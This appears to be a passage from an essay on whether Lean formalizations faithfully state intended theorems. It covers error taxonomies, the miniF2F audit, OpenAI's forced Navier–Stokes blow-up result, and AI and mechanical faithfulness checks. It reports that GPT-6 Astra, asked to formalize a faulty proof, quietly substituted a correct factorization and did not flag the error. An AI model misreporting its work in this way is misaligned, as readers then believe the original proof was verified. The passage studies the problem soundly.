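The arrow means "if ... then", so the theorem requires only a number $p$ such that *if* $p$ is prime, then 6 divides it. The number 4 satisfies this because it isn't prime, and logicians count an "if ... then" statement with a false condition as true. The error turns a false claim into a trivial theorem. The translator should have used `∧`, which means "and". The arrow is right for "every" statements such as "every prime is at least 2", which with `∧` would become the false claim that every natural number is both prime and at least 2.

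A theorem can also become trivial because its hypotheses contradict each other. If $x$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, then $x^2 < x$. A translator who declares the wrong type of number gets this:

```
theorem square_smaller (x : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < x) (h₁ : x < 1) : x ^ 2 < x
```

No natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the theorem is vacuously true. Lean would also accept a proof of `x ^ 2 > x` from the same hypotheses. The intended theorem about real numbers is true, but the Lean proof gives no evidence for it.

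Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, and therefore either false or at least as hard to prove. For example, every prime greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the claim is false, because 2 is an even prime. Dropping part of the conclusion makes a theorem easier to prove. Checking that 2 and −2 solve $x^2 = 4$, for instance, takes less work than proving that they are the only solutions.

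Sometimes the translator picks the wrong definition from the library. Mathlib's `Nat.log 2 n` is the base-2 logarithm of $n$ rounded down to a whole number. If the translator uses it for the ordinary logarithm, the identity $\log_2(ab) = \log_2 a + \log_2 b$ becomes false. For $a = b = 3$, the left side is `Nat.log 2 9`, which is 3, and the right side is 1 + 1. The wrong definition can also make a false claim provable. `Nat.log 2 10 = 3` is true, though the ordinary logarithm is about 3.32. Mathlib's definition is sound, so reviewing the library would not have prevented this mistake.

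Even a missing pair of parentheses can change a theorem. Lean parses `∑ k ∈ Finset.range 3, k + 1` as $(0 + 1 + 2) + 1$, which is 4. A translator who meant to sum the values of $k + 1$ would have expected 6.

### A classification of errors

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) sorts mismatches between formal and intended statements into 28 categories of error. Semantic errors change the mathematical content, constraint errors change the conditions under which a statement holds, and implementation errors come from how Lean computes or interprets an expression.

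| Group | Where the error lies | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Logic | Quantifier too strong; quantifier too weak; wrong logical connective |
| Semantic | Mathematical objects | Wrong type of object; function; operator; exponent; coefficient or constant; index; order relation |
| Semantic | Concepts | Infinity; maximum or minimum; size of a set; integration or differentiation; geometry |
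| Constraint | Variables | Positivity; other bounds; domain; other constraints |
| Constraint | Ranges of sums, products and index sets | Shifted range; range of the wrong size |
| Constraint | Parts of the statement | Missing premise; redundant premise; incorrect premise; wrong conclusion; faulty helper definition |
| Implementation | Lean's conventions | Truncation, as in 3 − 5 = 0; operator precedence, as with missing parentheses |

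Some errors fit several categories, so Wang and colleagues rank the categories. Specific categories take priority over those that only name a part of the statement, so a wrong connective in a theorem's conclusion counts as a connective error. The categories describe what the translator did, and most don't show whether the error made the theorem easier or harder. For example, the same category includes a missing positivity condition, which makes a theorem stronger, and an unnecessary one, which makes it weaker.

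To develop the list, they read about 2,000 mismatched pairs of written and formal statements. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors into 17,825 correct pairs, which produced 70,832 wrong statements. Lean compiled 80% of these. The rest failed mainly because of outdated syntax and library conflicts, which are unrelated to the inserted errors. The fact that a statement compiles is therefore almost no evidence that it has the right meaning.

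Wang and colleagues kept 52,521 examples after a second check of the labels. Missing premises were the most common error, at about 14%. That figure depends on which errors Claude could insert into the statements it was given, so it is a poor guide to how often translators make that mistake.

### Errors in a standard benchmark

To find out how often formal statements differ from the intended ones in practice, people have to read actual translations. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, did this for miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from textbooks and competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem is stated in English and in Lean, and researchers use the set to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. The three checked every pair by hand, asking whether a contestant who proved the Lean version would deserve credit for the original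 problem.

The English and Lean statements differed in more than half of the problems. About 40% of the Lean statements contained an error, and 16 were impossible to prove. One of these was supposed to state that the product of the numbers $1 + 1/2^k$, for $k$ from 1 to $n$, is always less than 5/2, but it lacked a pair of parentheses. Every AI system tested on these 16 statements had lost marks for not proving them. After they were corrected, a system called Goedel-V2 proved 9 of them.

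Many more statements were too easy. In a problem from a 2000 American competition, $A$, $M$ and $C$ are non-negative integers that add up to 12, and the task is to find the maximum of $AMC + AM + MC + AC$. The answer is 112, but the Lean theorem stated only that the expression is at most 112. The theorem would still be true with 200 in place of 112, so a proof of it doesn't confirm the answer. The corrected version requires that some choice of $A$, $M$ and $C$ reach the maximum. In an Olympiad problem from 1983, the task is to prove an inequality and find when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the second part.

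The audit classifies 88 statements as simplified and 81 as "excessively simplified". If these groups and the 16 unprovable statements don't overlap, they total 185, or 38% of the set, which fits the overall figure of about 40%. The simplifications raised test scores substantially. Of 36 excessively simplified problems in one half of the set, Goedel-V2 proved 31 in their original form and 19 after correction. An older system, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, fell from 26 to 7.

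Some of what the audit counts as an error is debatable. A problem from 1990 asks for the positive number $x$ that solves an equation with three fractions. With $a$ standing for $x^2 - 10x - 29$, the equation is

$$\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{a-16} = \frac{2}{a-40}.$$

The original Lean version had three hypotheses, one for each denominator, stating that it isn't zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed them because the contestants weren't given them. But anyone reading the equation on paper assumes its denominators aren't zero, so the original version was arguably a faithful translation.

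Removing the hypotheses adds no false solutions here. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so if $a = 0$, the first fraction is 0 and the left side is $-1/16$, while the right side is $-1/20$. The equation fails in the same way at $a = 16$ and $a = 40$. The only positive solution is therefore still 13, but the theorem takes more work to prove because the prover has to rule out those three cases.

Another problem is to find the distance between the two points where the curve $y = x^2$ meets the line $x + y = 1$. The original Lean version used four real numbers for the coordinates of the points. In the audit, this counts as an excessive simplification, although the Lean version states the correct distance for any two different intersection points. The 40% figure therefore covers some statements that are true and relevant but include part of what the contestant was supposed to work out. This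 is a serious defect in a test of problem-solving, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

A second set of expert labels, called ConsistencyCheck, covers the same 488 problems and 371 from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics. According to Wang and colleagues, experts judged about a third of the pairs in this larger set to be mismatched, which suggests that the trouble with miniF2F isn't just a product of one strict audit. Old formal statements also need maintenance. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing whole documents, reports that 66 statements in the set needed updated notation to work with a 2026 version of Lean. Another 10 no longer worked because the library had changed, and 14 of the ProofNet entries were definitions with nothing to prove.

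People wrote most of these faulty statements, but AI translators make similar mistakes. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts read translations of miniF2F by the AI system Herald, and the experts judged about 66% of them correct. An AI judge had rated 97% correct, so relying on it would have meant missing most of the errors. About 16% of Herald's failures on the test half of the set involved a maximum or minimum, compared with less than 4.5% of the errors Claude inserted.

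The audit also tested pairs of AI systems, in which one translates a problem and the other proves the translated statement. With Kimina as the translator and Goedel-V2 as the prover, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems in the original test half. The score fell to 49.2% when proofs of oversimplified statements were not counted, which means that more than a third of the accepted proofs were of statements that were too easy.

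### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

Competition problems have a fixed wording and a known answer, which makes a mistranslation fairly easy to recognize. Research mathematics is harder to translate. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Peter Scholze's Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a recent theorem of his in Lean, needed a team of experts for a whole month just to translate the statement of one key theorem. Even a perfect translation doesn't help if the written question is looser than what people meant to ask, which many mathematicians think happened with the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

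The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

$$\partial_t u + (u \cdot \nabla)u - \nu \Delta u + \nabla \pi = f, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, $\pi$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity, and $f$ is an external force such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Since no real fluid can move infinitely fast, a blow-up would mean the equations stop describing the fluid.

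In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution. Charles Fefferman's official problem statement has four options, A to D, and a proof of any one of them would count. Options A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, and B and D are the corresponding claims for a flow that repeats periodically. In outline:

- Option A: with no external force, every suitable smooth starting flow leads to a solution that stays smooth forever.
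- Option C: for some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force, no solution stays smooth forever.

Options A and C could both be true, since a fluid might always stay smooth without any force and still blow up under the right one. If A is false, then C is true, because the force in C may be zero. Proving C is therefore easier than proving that a fluid can blow up without any force.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of options C and D. OpenAI had given A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. A Lean version took another 17 hours. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

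The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a limited region, that makes the fluid's top speed grow without bound as time approaches 1, while its total energy stays finite. The approach, known as forcing, came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American.

One chooses the flow first, substitutes it into the left side of the first equation, and calls the result $f$, so any smooth flow satisfies the equation for *some* force. It is hard to find a flow that blows up while $f$ stays smooth, even at the moment of blow-up. The terms on the left become enormous, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

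Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren have written a more readable account of how OpenAI's proof achieves this, without claiming any new mathematics. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructs a spinning flow that shrinks and speeds up, but its leftover force is far from smooth. *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) adds rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels the singular part, and further corrections leave a smooth force.

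### What is still unsolved

OpenAI's announcement first presents the result as a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and mentions the external force only further down. Many specialists had wanted an answer without that force. In Howlett's Scientific American article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, says that the Clay problem is settled but "the most important problem is unsolved". That problem is whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion alone, and options A and B are still open.

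Córdoba defended including a force, pointing out that every known fluid is under some external force. Martínez-Zoroa acknowledged that most other groups had studied the case without one. Both are right, but a force like gravity has a simple form, whereas the force in OpenAI's proof is what remains after a delicate cancellation. A blow-up caused by such a force is little evidence of how water behaves without an external force.

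Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, prove that the force can't be removed from OpenAI's flow as long as the flow keeps two of its features. The first is a limit on how fast the flow grows near the point of blow-up. When the flow is averaged around its axis, its speed towards or away from the axis is at most a constant times $\tau^{-1/2}$, where $\tau$ is the time left before blow-up. The averaged speeds along and around the axis may grow slightly faster, and there are matching limits on how sharply all three speeds vary in space. The second feature is that the flow is perfectly symmetric about the axis inside a small, shrinking ball.

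Their theorem is that a flow with both features can't blow up at that point if the force is real analytic in space and the force and its first and second derivatives stay bounded there. A function is real analytic if it equals a power series near every point, so its values in one small region determine it everywhere. Zero force and uniform gravity both qualify. A smooth force needn't be real analytic. OpenAI's isn't, because it is exactly zero in one region and non-zero in the next.

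The proof uses this difference. If the force is real analytic, an older theorem implies that the flow is also real analytic at each moment before the supposed blow-up. Since the flow is symmetric inside the small ball, it must then be symmetric throughout the larger region around it. The limits on the averaged flow therefore apply to the whole flow. Constantin and colleagues show separately that a symmetric flow within those limits can't blow up.

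Howlett concludes from this that OpenAI's result will never resolve the question mathematicians care about. That is fair for this particular construction, but the theorem doesn't exclude every blow-up without a force. A flow without a symmetric core, or one that grows at different rates, might still blow up. Constantin and colleagues don't claim to have checked OpenAI's proof, and their theorem would hold even if that proof were wrong.

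It is less clear how special the force has to be. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) uses OpenAI's solution to show that, for a fluid that starts at rest, forces that cause a blow-up lie arbitrarily close to any smooth force. This holds only if the measure of closeness gives little weight to fine detail (technically, if it counts less than half a derivative in space). The proof makes the fluid still in a small region and inserts a scaled-down copy of OpenAI's blow-up there. Each new force therefore contains a small version of the old one, so the result doesn't answer the complaint that the force is artificial.

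### Whether the official problem was settled

The reply to all these objections is that OpenAI solved the problem as written. Howlett and Silvestre both agree that the proof unambiguously answers the official question. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", though the institute still had to evaluate the work and decide who deserves credit.

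Howlett describes option C as a loophole that the AI system found and exploited. That is a little unfair to the system, because option C, which allows a force, had been in the official statement for 26 years, and OpenAI had assigned it to some of the agents by name. "Loophole" describes the problem statement better than it describes anything the agents did. If the institute had wanted only an answer about undisturbed fluids, it could have required the force to be zero in all four options.

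Option C also shows a limit of statement fidelity. Leaving aside a mismatch between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code, suppose that someone translates option C into Lean without error. The Lean statement will then match the official text, and the kernel will rightly accept a valid proof. The objection that the force makes the result less interesting depends on knowing why people asked the question, which neither text explains. A reader who sees only "Navier–Stokes solved, verified in Lean" can easily believe that options A and B are settled too. Adding "with an external force" would prevent that mistake.

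## Testing whether a formal statement is faithful

A kernel can only compare formal expressions with other formal expressions. The intended theorem is a sentence in a textbook or an idea in someone's head, so a kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches it. Translating the sentence into Lean first wouldn't help, because that translation is what needs checking. Every test of statement fidelity therefore depends at some point on a reader of ordinary language, although some tests leave that reader much less to do.

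### Compiling

The easiest test is whether the statement compiles. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

Working without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, but the number that compiled and were rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing until the errors stop can end up with valid Lean that states a different theorem. In one translation, the condition that every loop in a region can shrink to a point became the condition that *some* loop can. A loop that stays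 at a single point satisfies this, so the condition always holds.

### Proving equivalence to a reference

If a trusted Lean version of the theorem already exists, Lean can compare the new version with it. Let $P$ be the trusted statement and $Q$ the new one. A family of metrics called BEq counts them as equivalent if a limited search finds two proofs that Lean accepts:

- a proof of $Q$ that uses $P$
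- a proof of $P$ that uses $Q$

The limits on the search and the requirement to use the other statement are essential, because in ordinary logic any two theorems are equivalent. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A short proof that has to use the other statement is much better evidence that the two have the same content.

When the search fails, BEq gives no verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with 183 other translations of the same statements, all of which the two judges had accepted. BEq certified 113 of the 183 pairs, or 62%. It certified all 46 pairs whose code was the same after normalization, but only 67 of the 137 pairs with different code. Most of the remaining 70 pairs are probably equivalent, but the search didn't find the proofs.

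The larger limitation is that BEq needs a reference formalization. A new theorem usually has none, and if one exists, someone had to check it against the written theorem.

### Asking a language model

In direct judgment, a language model receives the written theorem and the Lean statement and decides whether they match. Back-translation splits this job into two steps. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use both methods in formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. For back-translation, they remove all comments from the Lean code and ask one model to translate the statement into English. A second model then compares the translation with the original equation.

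The first model never sees the original, so it can't read the intended meaning into the code. But it can overlook one of Lean's conventions. Given the statement `n - 1 + 1 = n` for natural numbers, which is false at $n = 0$ because Lean defines $0 - 1$ as $0$, it might write "for every natural number $n$, $n - 1 + 1 = n$". That would match the original, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the error.

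Mei and Douglas planted 160 errors in Lean versions of DLMF equations. Direct judgment by GPT-5.5 caught 155 and back-translation caught 152. Back-translation did worst on the 12 errors that dropped part of the source, catching 7, while direct judgment caught all 12. Both methods also raised false alarms. On 40 statements, 38 of them correct, back-translation flagged 9. When Mei and Douglas renamed the variables in these statements, which can't change the meaning, it flagged 12.

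Researchers have also trained models specifically to check whether formal statements are faithful. CriticLean is one of the better known. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested it on MA-Align, a set of 200 theorem statements and definitions from graduate textbooks. Another AI model had translated them into Lean, all the translations compiled, and annotators had labelled each one as aligned or misaligned with the original. The larger version of CriticLean had scored 83% and 86% on two earlier sets of easier mathematics. On MA-Align, it correctly judged 80% of the definitions and 75% of the theorem statements. The smaller version correctly judged 56% of the theorem statements, not much better than guessing, since Patel and colleagues had chosen the items to balance the two labels.

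GPT-5.2 reached 86% accuracy on definitions and 80% on statements without special training, though its prompt included worked examples from the same collection of textbooks. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judges erred mostly by passing wrong translations or by failing correct ones.

### Errors in both directions

Zhang and colleagues did separate the two kinds of error, accepting an unfaithful translation and rejecting a faithful one. Their best-equipped system, a GPT-5.2 agent with a search tool, a drafting tool and Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled. The two judges accepted 131 and rejected 67. Three people reviewed every rejection, and a majority considered 13 of the 67 faithful. An expert reviewed 70 of the acceptances and found 3 unfaithful. If the other acceptances have the same error rate, about 60 of the 198 translations were unfaithful, and the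 judges accepted about 9% of the unfaithful translations and rejected about 9% of the faithful ones.

The same judges also assessed translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Human reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the judges accepted, or 96%. However, 47 of the 53 translations that compiled were right, so accepting all of them would have been correct 89% of the time. The judges accepted 2 of the 6 wrong translations. Six is too few for a reliable rate, but the example shows that a high confirmation rate can partly reflect how few wrong statements the test contains.

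The table gives error rates calculated from Mei and Douglas's results on two sets of statements. ProofNet is the undergraduate collection, with labels from a separate audit. The DLMF set mixes correct statements with planted errors and mistakes from the project's history. LeanScorer, which here also uses GPT-5.5, splits a statement into parts and has the model judge each one. The combined method rejects a statement if direct judgment, back-translation or a mechanical check finds a problem.

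| Test set | Share wrong | Method | Wrong statements accepted | Correct statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet (367) | 56% | GPT-5.5 | 13% | 8% |
| ProofNet | 56% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 1% |
| ProofNet | 56% | LeanScorer | 8% | 28% |
| ProofNet | 56% | Combined method | 7% | 15% |
| DLMF (471) | 61% | GPT-5.5 | 10% | 18% |
| DLMF | 61% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | 12% |
| DLMF | 61% | Combined method | 2% | 45% |

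The 2% in the last row makes the results look better than they are, because 76 of the 289 wrong statements in the DLMF set were found using the same numerical and vacuity checks. On ProofNet, which is a fairer test, the combined method accepted about half as many wrong statements as GPT-5.5 alone but rejected almost twice as many correct ones. Of the 204 wrong ProofNet statements, 75 are fairly harmless because they are stronger than the original.

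A fixed judge's rejections also mean less as translators improve. Suppose a share $e$ of the statements is wrong, and the judge accepts a share $m$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $f$ of the correct ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

If $m$ and $f$ are both 10% and 30% of the statements are wrong, 79% of the rejected statements are actually wrong. If only 1% of the statements are wrong, that figure falls to 8%. Acceptances become more reliable, with the share of accepted statements that are wrong falling from about 4.5% to 0.1%.

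Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a review by two AI models found real translation errors in only 4 of them. The review misses about one error in six, and one of the reviewers, Opus 5.5, was checking some of its own translations. Independently of any reviewer, Lean proved nine pairs of statements equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded the two statements in each pair differently.

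### Finding every defect

A judge can correctly say that a statement is wrong without finding everything that is wrong with it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark to measure this. It has 460 items, of which 296 are unfaithful, and each comes with the definitions and conventions needed to understand it. A model has to link phrases in the written statement to the matching pieces of Lean and label each link as faithful or not, and one unfaithful link makes the whole item unfaithful.

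GPT-6 Astra was the best of the eight models tested at finding defects. It judged whether an item was faithful with 93% accuracy, averaged over the faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34% of the unfaithful items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. The scoring is strict about where a defect begins and ends, but a more lenient rule raises these figures only to 39% and 10%. Fixing only the defects the model reports will therefore often leave a statement that is still wrong.

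Sometimes there isn't enough information to decide whether a formal statement is faithful. Feng and colleagues prepared 85 such items by removing the information that settles the question. One is Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The Lean version includes equilateral triangles, which is right if "isosceles" means at least two equal sides and wrong if it means exactly two, as it did for Euclid. Astra recognized only 28% of the 85 items as impossible to decide. It called the Euclid translation faithful in all three attempts, although it judged the translation correctly under either definition when told which one applied.

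### Numerical tests, vacuity checks and known consequences

Some tests use a computation instead of a model's judgment. In a numerical test, a program picks values for the variables and calculates both sides of an equation. A wrong sign or a missing factor shows up almost immediately. The test is bad at detecting missing conditions, because a random sample of real numbers will almost never include the single point where a formula fails. It also can't detect that a Lean theorem covers only positive numbers when the original covers all numbers, since the narrower theorem is true.

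In the experiments by Mei and Douglas, the numerical test caught 111 of the 160 planted errors and flagged none of the 80 original and renamed statements. On ProofNet it flagged 85 statements, all labelled wrong. But language models had already caught nearly all of these, and the mechanical checks together added only three more.

The numerical test was more useful on an earlier release of Zhang and colleagues' dataset. It flagged 41 statements that had been labelled correct on GPT-5.2's judgment, and expert review found a real defect in every one, usually in the written source. One source made a claim about any function $f$ that is differentiable around the closed unit disk and has $f(0) \neq 0$. Let $T_m(z)$ be the power series of $f$ around 0, cut off after the $z^m$ term. The claim was that a single constant $C$ satisfies

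$$\left| 1 - \frac{T_m(z)}{f(0)} \right| \leq C|z|^{m+1}$$

for all $m$ and all $|z| \leq 1$. For $f(z) = e^z$ and $m = 1$, this says that $|z| \leq C|z|^2$, which fails when $z$ is close to 0. The language models had called the Lean version faithful, and they were right. A numerical test checks whether the formal statement is true, so a failure may mean that the original is false.

A vacuity check tests whether a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other. Mei and Douglas take a finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement, and check whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof does not depend on the conclusion, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses.

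The idea came from a DLMF entry about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros in order of distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them in order of their real parts. No such list can include every zero, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. This made the hypotheses contradictory, but every language model that judged the statement accepted it. A review of the proof exposed the problem, and the check then confirmed it.

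This check needs a finished proof, which is probably why it caught none of the 20 planted errors with impossible hypotheses. GPT-5.5 caught all 20 by reading the statements.

One can also test a formal statement by proving things that should follow from it. The faulty definition of "odd" from earlier, `∃ b, a = b + 1`, lets Lean prove that 3 is odd, so the mistake only shows up when we try to prove that 2 is *not* odd. We need negative examples like this to catch definitions that are too broad, and positive examples to catch those that are too narrow.

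Deriving a known consequence from a theorem is weak evidence that its formal statement is faithful if Lean could have proved the consequence without the theorem. Sutherland's check of the Riemann Hypothesis was good because the equivalent statements he tested were unproved before Alpöge's result, so a weaker theorem would almost certainly not have implied them.

### Expert reading

All the error rates above use human judgment as the standard, but experts sometimes disagree. When three reviewers read Aristotle's translations for Zhang and colleagues, pairs of them agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. The reviewers also disagreed about another system's translation of the theorem that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets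 the hypotheses in Lean, and the Lean statement is false. The reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and Gemini gave it 10.

Checks in Lean later showed that the majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One had a stronger hypothesis about an infinite series than the original, which two of the three reviewers and both AI judges missed. Expert reading is still useful, but these errors suggest that experts should also try small examples in Lean, since testing the zero matrix makes the matrix error obvious.

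### A critic at the entrance

In a fully automated pipeline, one AI system translates a theorem into Lean, another judges the translation, a third finds a proof, and the kernel checks the proof. Only the kernel's check is formal. The judge is a language model reading ordinary mathematical prose, so the pipeline still relies on natural-language critique to decide which theorem the kernel will certify. With error rates like those of Zhang and colleagues' judges, about 4% of the statements that pass the critic are mistranslated, and the kernel cannot detect them.

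The share of wrong statements among the *proved* theorems can be lower or higher than the 4% among the accepted statements, because false statements can't be proved, while those that are too weak are easier to prove. Whether it is lower or higher depends on which errors the critic tends to miss, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't measure that.

Having a person check whether formal statements are faithful avoids relying on an AI critic but takes time. Mei and Douglas send difficult cases to experts, and only a person can approve a statement that has failed the checks. Their library contains formal statements of 1,326 of the DLMF's 8,833 numbered equations, of which 641 have been verified.

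### Is a short statement easy to judge?

The critic's job of checking that a formal statement is faithful can be easy. A theorem may take one line to state and thousands of pages to prove, and the effort of checking the line doesn't grow with the length of the proof. For a target like the Riemann Hypothesis, which already had a short definition in Mathlib, formal checking reduces an impossible reading task to a manageable one.

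But a short Lean statement can depend on long definitions. Of the 460 FaithAlign items, 196 come from a logic textbook. According to Feng and colleagues, the typical written statement in this group is about 400 characters long, but the source passages needed to understand it total nearly 14,000. The Lean definitions behind the formal statement add more than 6,000. To judge the formal statement, a critic has to read all of this and notice where a definition differs from its source.

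The models compared the two statements reasonably well but often failed to follow a term back to its definition. Across all eight models, 75% of the defects that involved supporting material went unlocated, as did 94% of those that involved the supporting Lean definitions. Length alone doesn't explain these failures, because Astra was slightly better at finding defects in the logic items, whose supporting material is much longer than that of the other groups.

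Definitions that aren't in Mathlib are also harder to translate. When Patel and colleagues had AI systems formalize definitions from graduate textbooks, CriticLean rated 28% of those that matched something in Mathlib as correct, compared with 17% of those that didn't. The AI systems had probably seen Mathlib's versions in training. A new definition written for a single theorem also hasn't been tested by use in other proofs, so readers have less reason to trust it. If an AI system wrote both the definition and the proof, a critic may have to read hundreds of lines, any of which can change what the theorem means, and this work is similar to checking a proof. Proving known facts about each new definition is most valuable here, because it gives the definition some of the testing that Mathlib's definitions get from years of use.

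## When the formal proof differs from the written proof

Even when a formal statement matches the intended theorem exactly, Lean's acceptance of the formal proof may not show that the *written* proof is correct. Whether it does depends on what the translator was trying to do.

In guided proof search, the translator starts from a fixed formal statement and looks for any proof that Lean accepts, using the written proof for ideas. In faithful translation, the translator must express the written proof's own claims and inferences in Lean, including any that are wrong. Only faithful translation tests the written proof, because in guided search the translator may silently repair a mistake, as with the one-letter proof about even numbers.

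*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes guided search as a loop in which an AI system drafts a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. The loop doesn't check whether the accepted proof matches the written one. If the written proof contains an invalid step, Lean will reject any faithful draft, so the system can finish only by departing from the text. Success is still slight evidence for the written proof, since it rules out a false conclusion.

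### A wrong factorization

Their simplest example is the true claim that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is at least 0 for every real number $x \geq -1$. They supplied a faulty proof, which goes like this. The roots of $p$ are $-1$, which counts twice, and $1$, which counts once. So $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$, and this is at least 0 because neither factor is negative when $x \geq -1$.

At $x = 0$, the polynomial gives $p(0) = 1$, but the proof's factorization gives $(-1)(1)^2 = -1$. The claim about the factors also fails there, since $x - 1$ is negative. The proof swaps the multiplicities, and the correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. If the proof's factorization had been correct, the theorem would have been false.

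Bastounis and colleagues gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a proof with the correct multiplicities, and Lean accepted it. A proof of this kind needs only a few lines:

```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
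  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` in the line that starts with `have`. The tactic `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, would fail there, and the user would learn where the mistake is. No one could have done everything the request asked for, because a faithful translation of this argument doesn't compile, and the most useful reply would have said so. Anyone who sees only that Lean accepts the repaired version will think the original was correct.

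A model can also replace a correct proof with a different one. In another of their examples, $A$ is a real symmetric matrix, and the claim is that the trace of $A^2$, the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof switches to coordinates in which $A$ is diagonal, where the trace is the sum of the squares of $A$'s eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof keeps the original coordinates and shows that the trace equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of $A$.

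The matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$ has eigenvalues $\sqrt{5}$ and $-\sqrt{5}$. Their squares add up to 10, as do the squares of the four entries, $1 + 4 + 4 + 1$. Both proofs are valid, but the Lean proof never changes coordinates, so it would still have compiled if the written proof had contained a mistake in that step.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. In October 2026, Bastounis and colleagues reported two places where the paper and the code differ.

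One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each. Let $N$ be the derivative in a certain fixed direction, and let $F$ be a smooth function whose average is zero. The lemma is about the function $N^{-1}F$, the solution $\varphi$ of $N\varphi = F$ with average zero. Write $\|G\|_r$ for the largest absolute value that $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ takes. For every $m$, the paper and the Lean code have these bounds:

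$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_m \leq C_m\,\|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_m \leq K_m\,\|F\|_{m+5}$$

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of five extra derivatives of $F$ instead of four.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up a Fourier series, which expresses $F$ as a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies $k = (k_1, k_2)$. If $F$ has $m + 4$ bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency $k$ has size at most about $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Undoing $N$ can multiply this by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by about $|k|^m$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms converges for any power below $-2$, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary lemma that leaves $|k|^{-4}$, so it requires one more derivative than necessary.

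The paper's estimate is easy to confirm by hand, and the Lean code doesn't contradict it. But citing the four-derivative bound as "verified in Lean" would be wrong, because the corresponding Lean theorems all require five derivatives.

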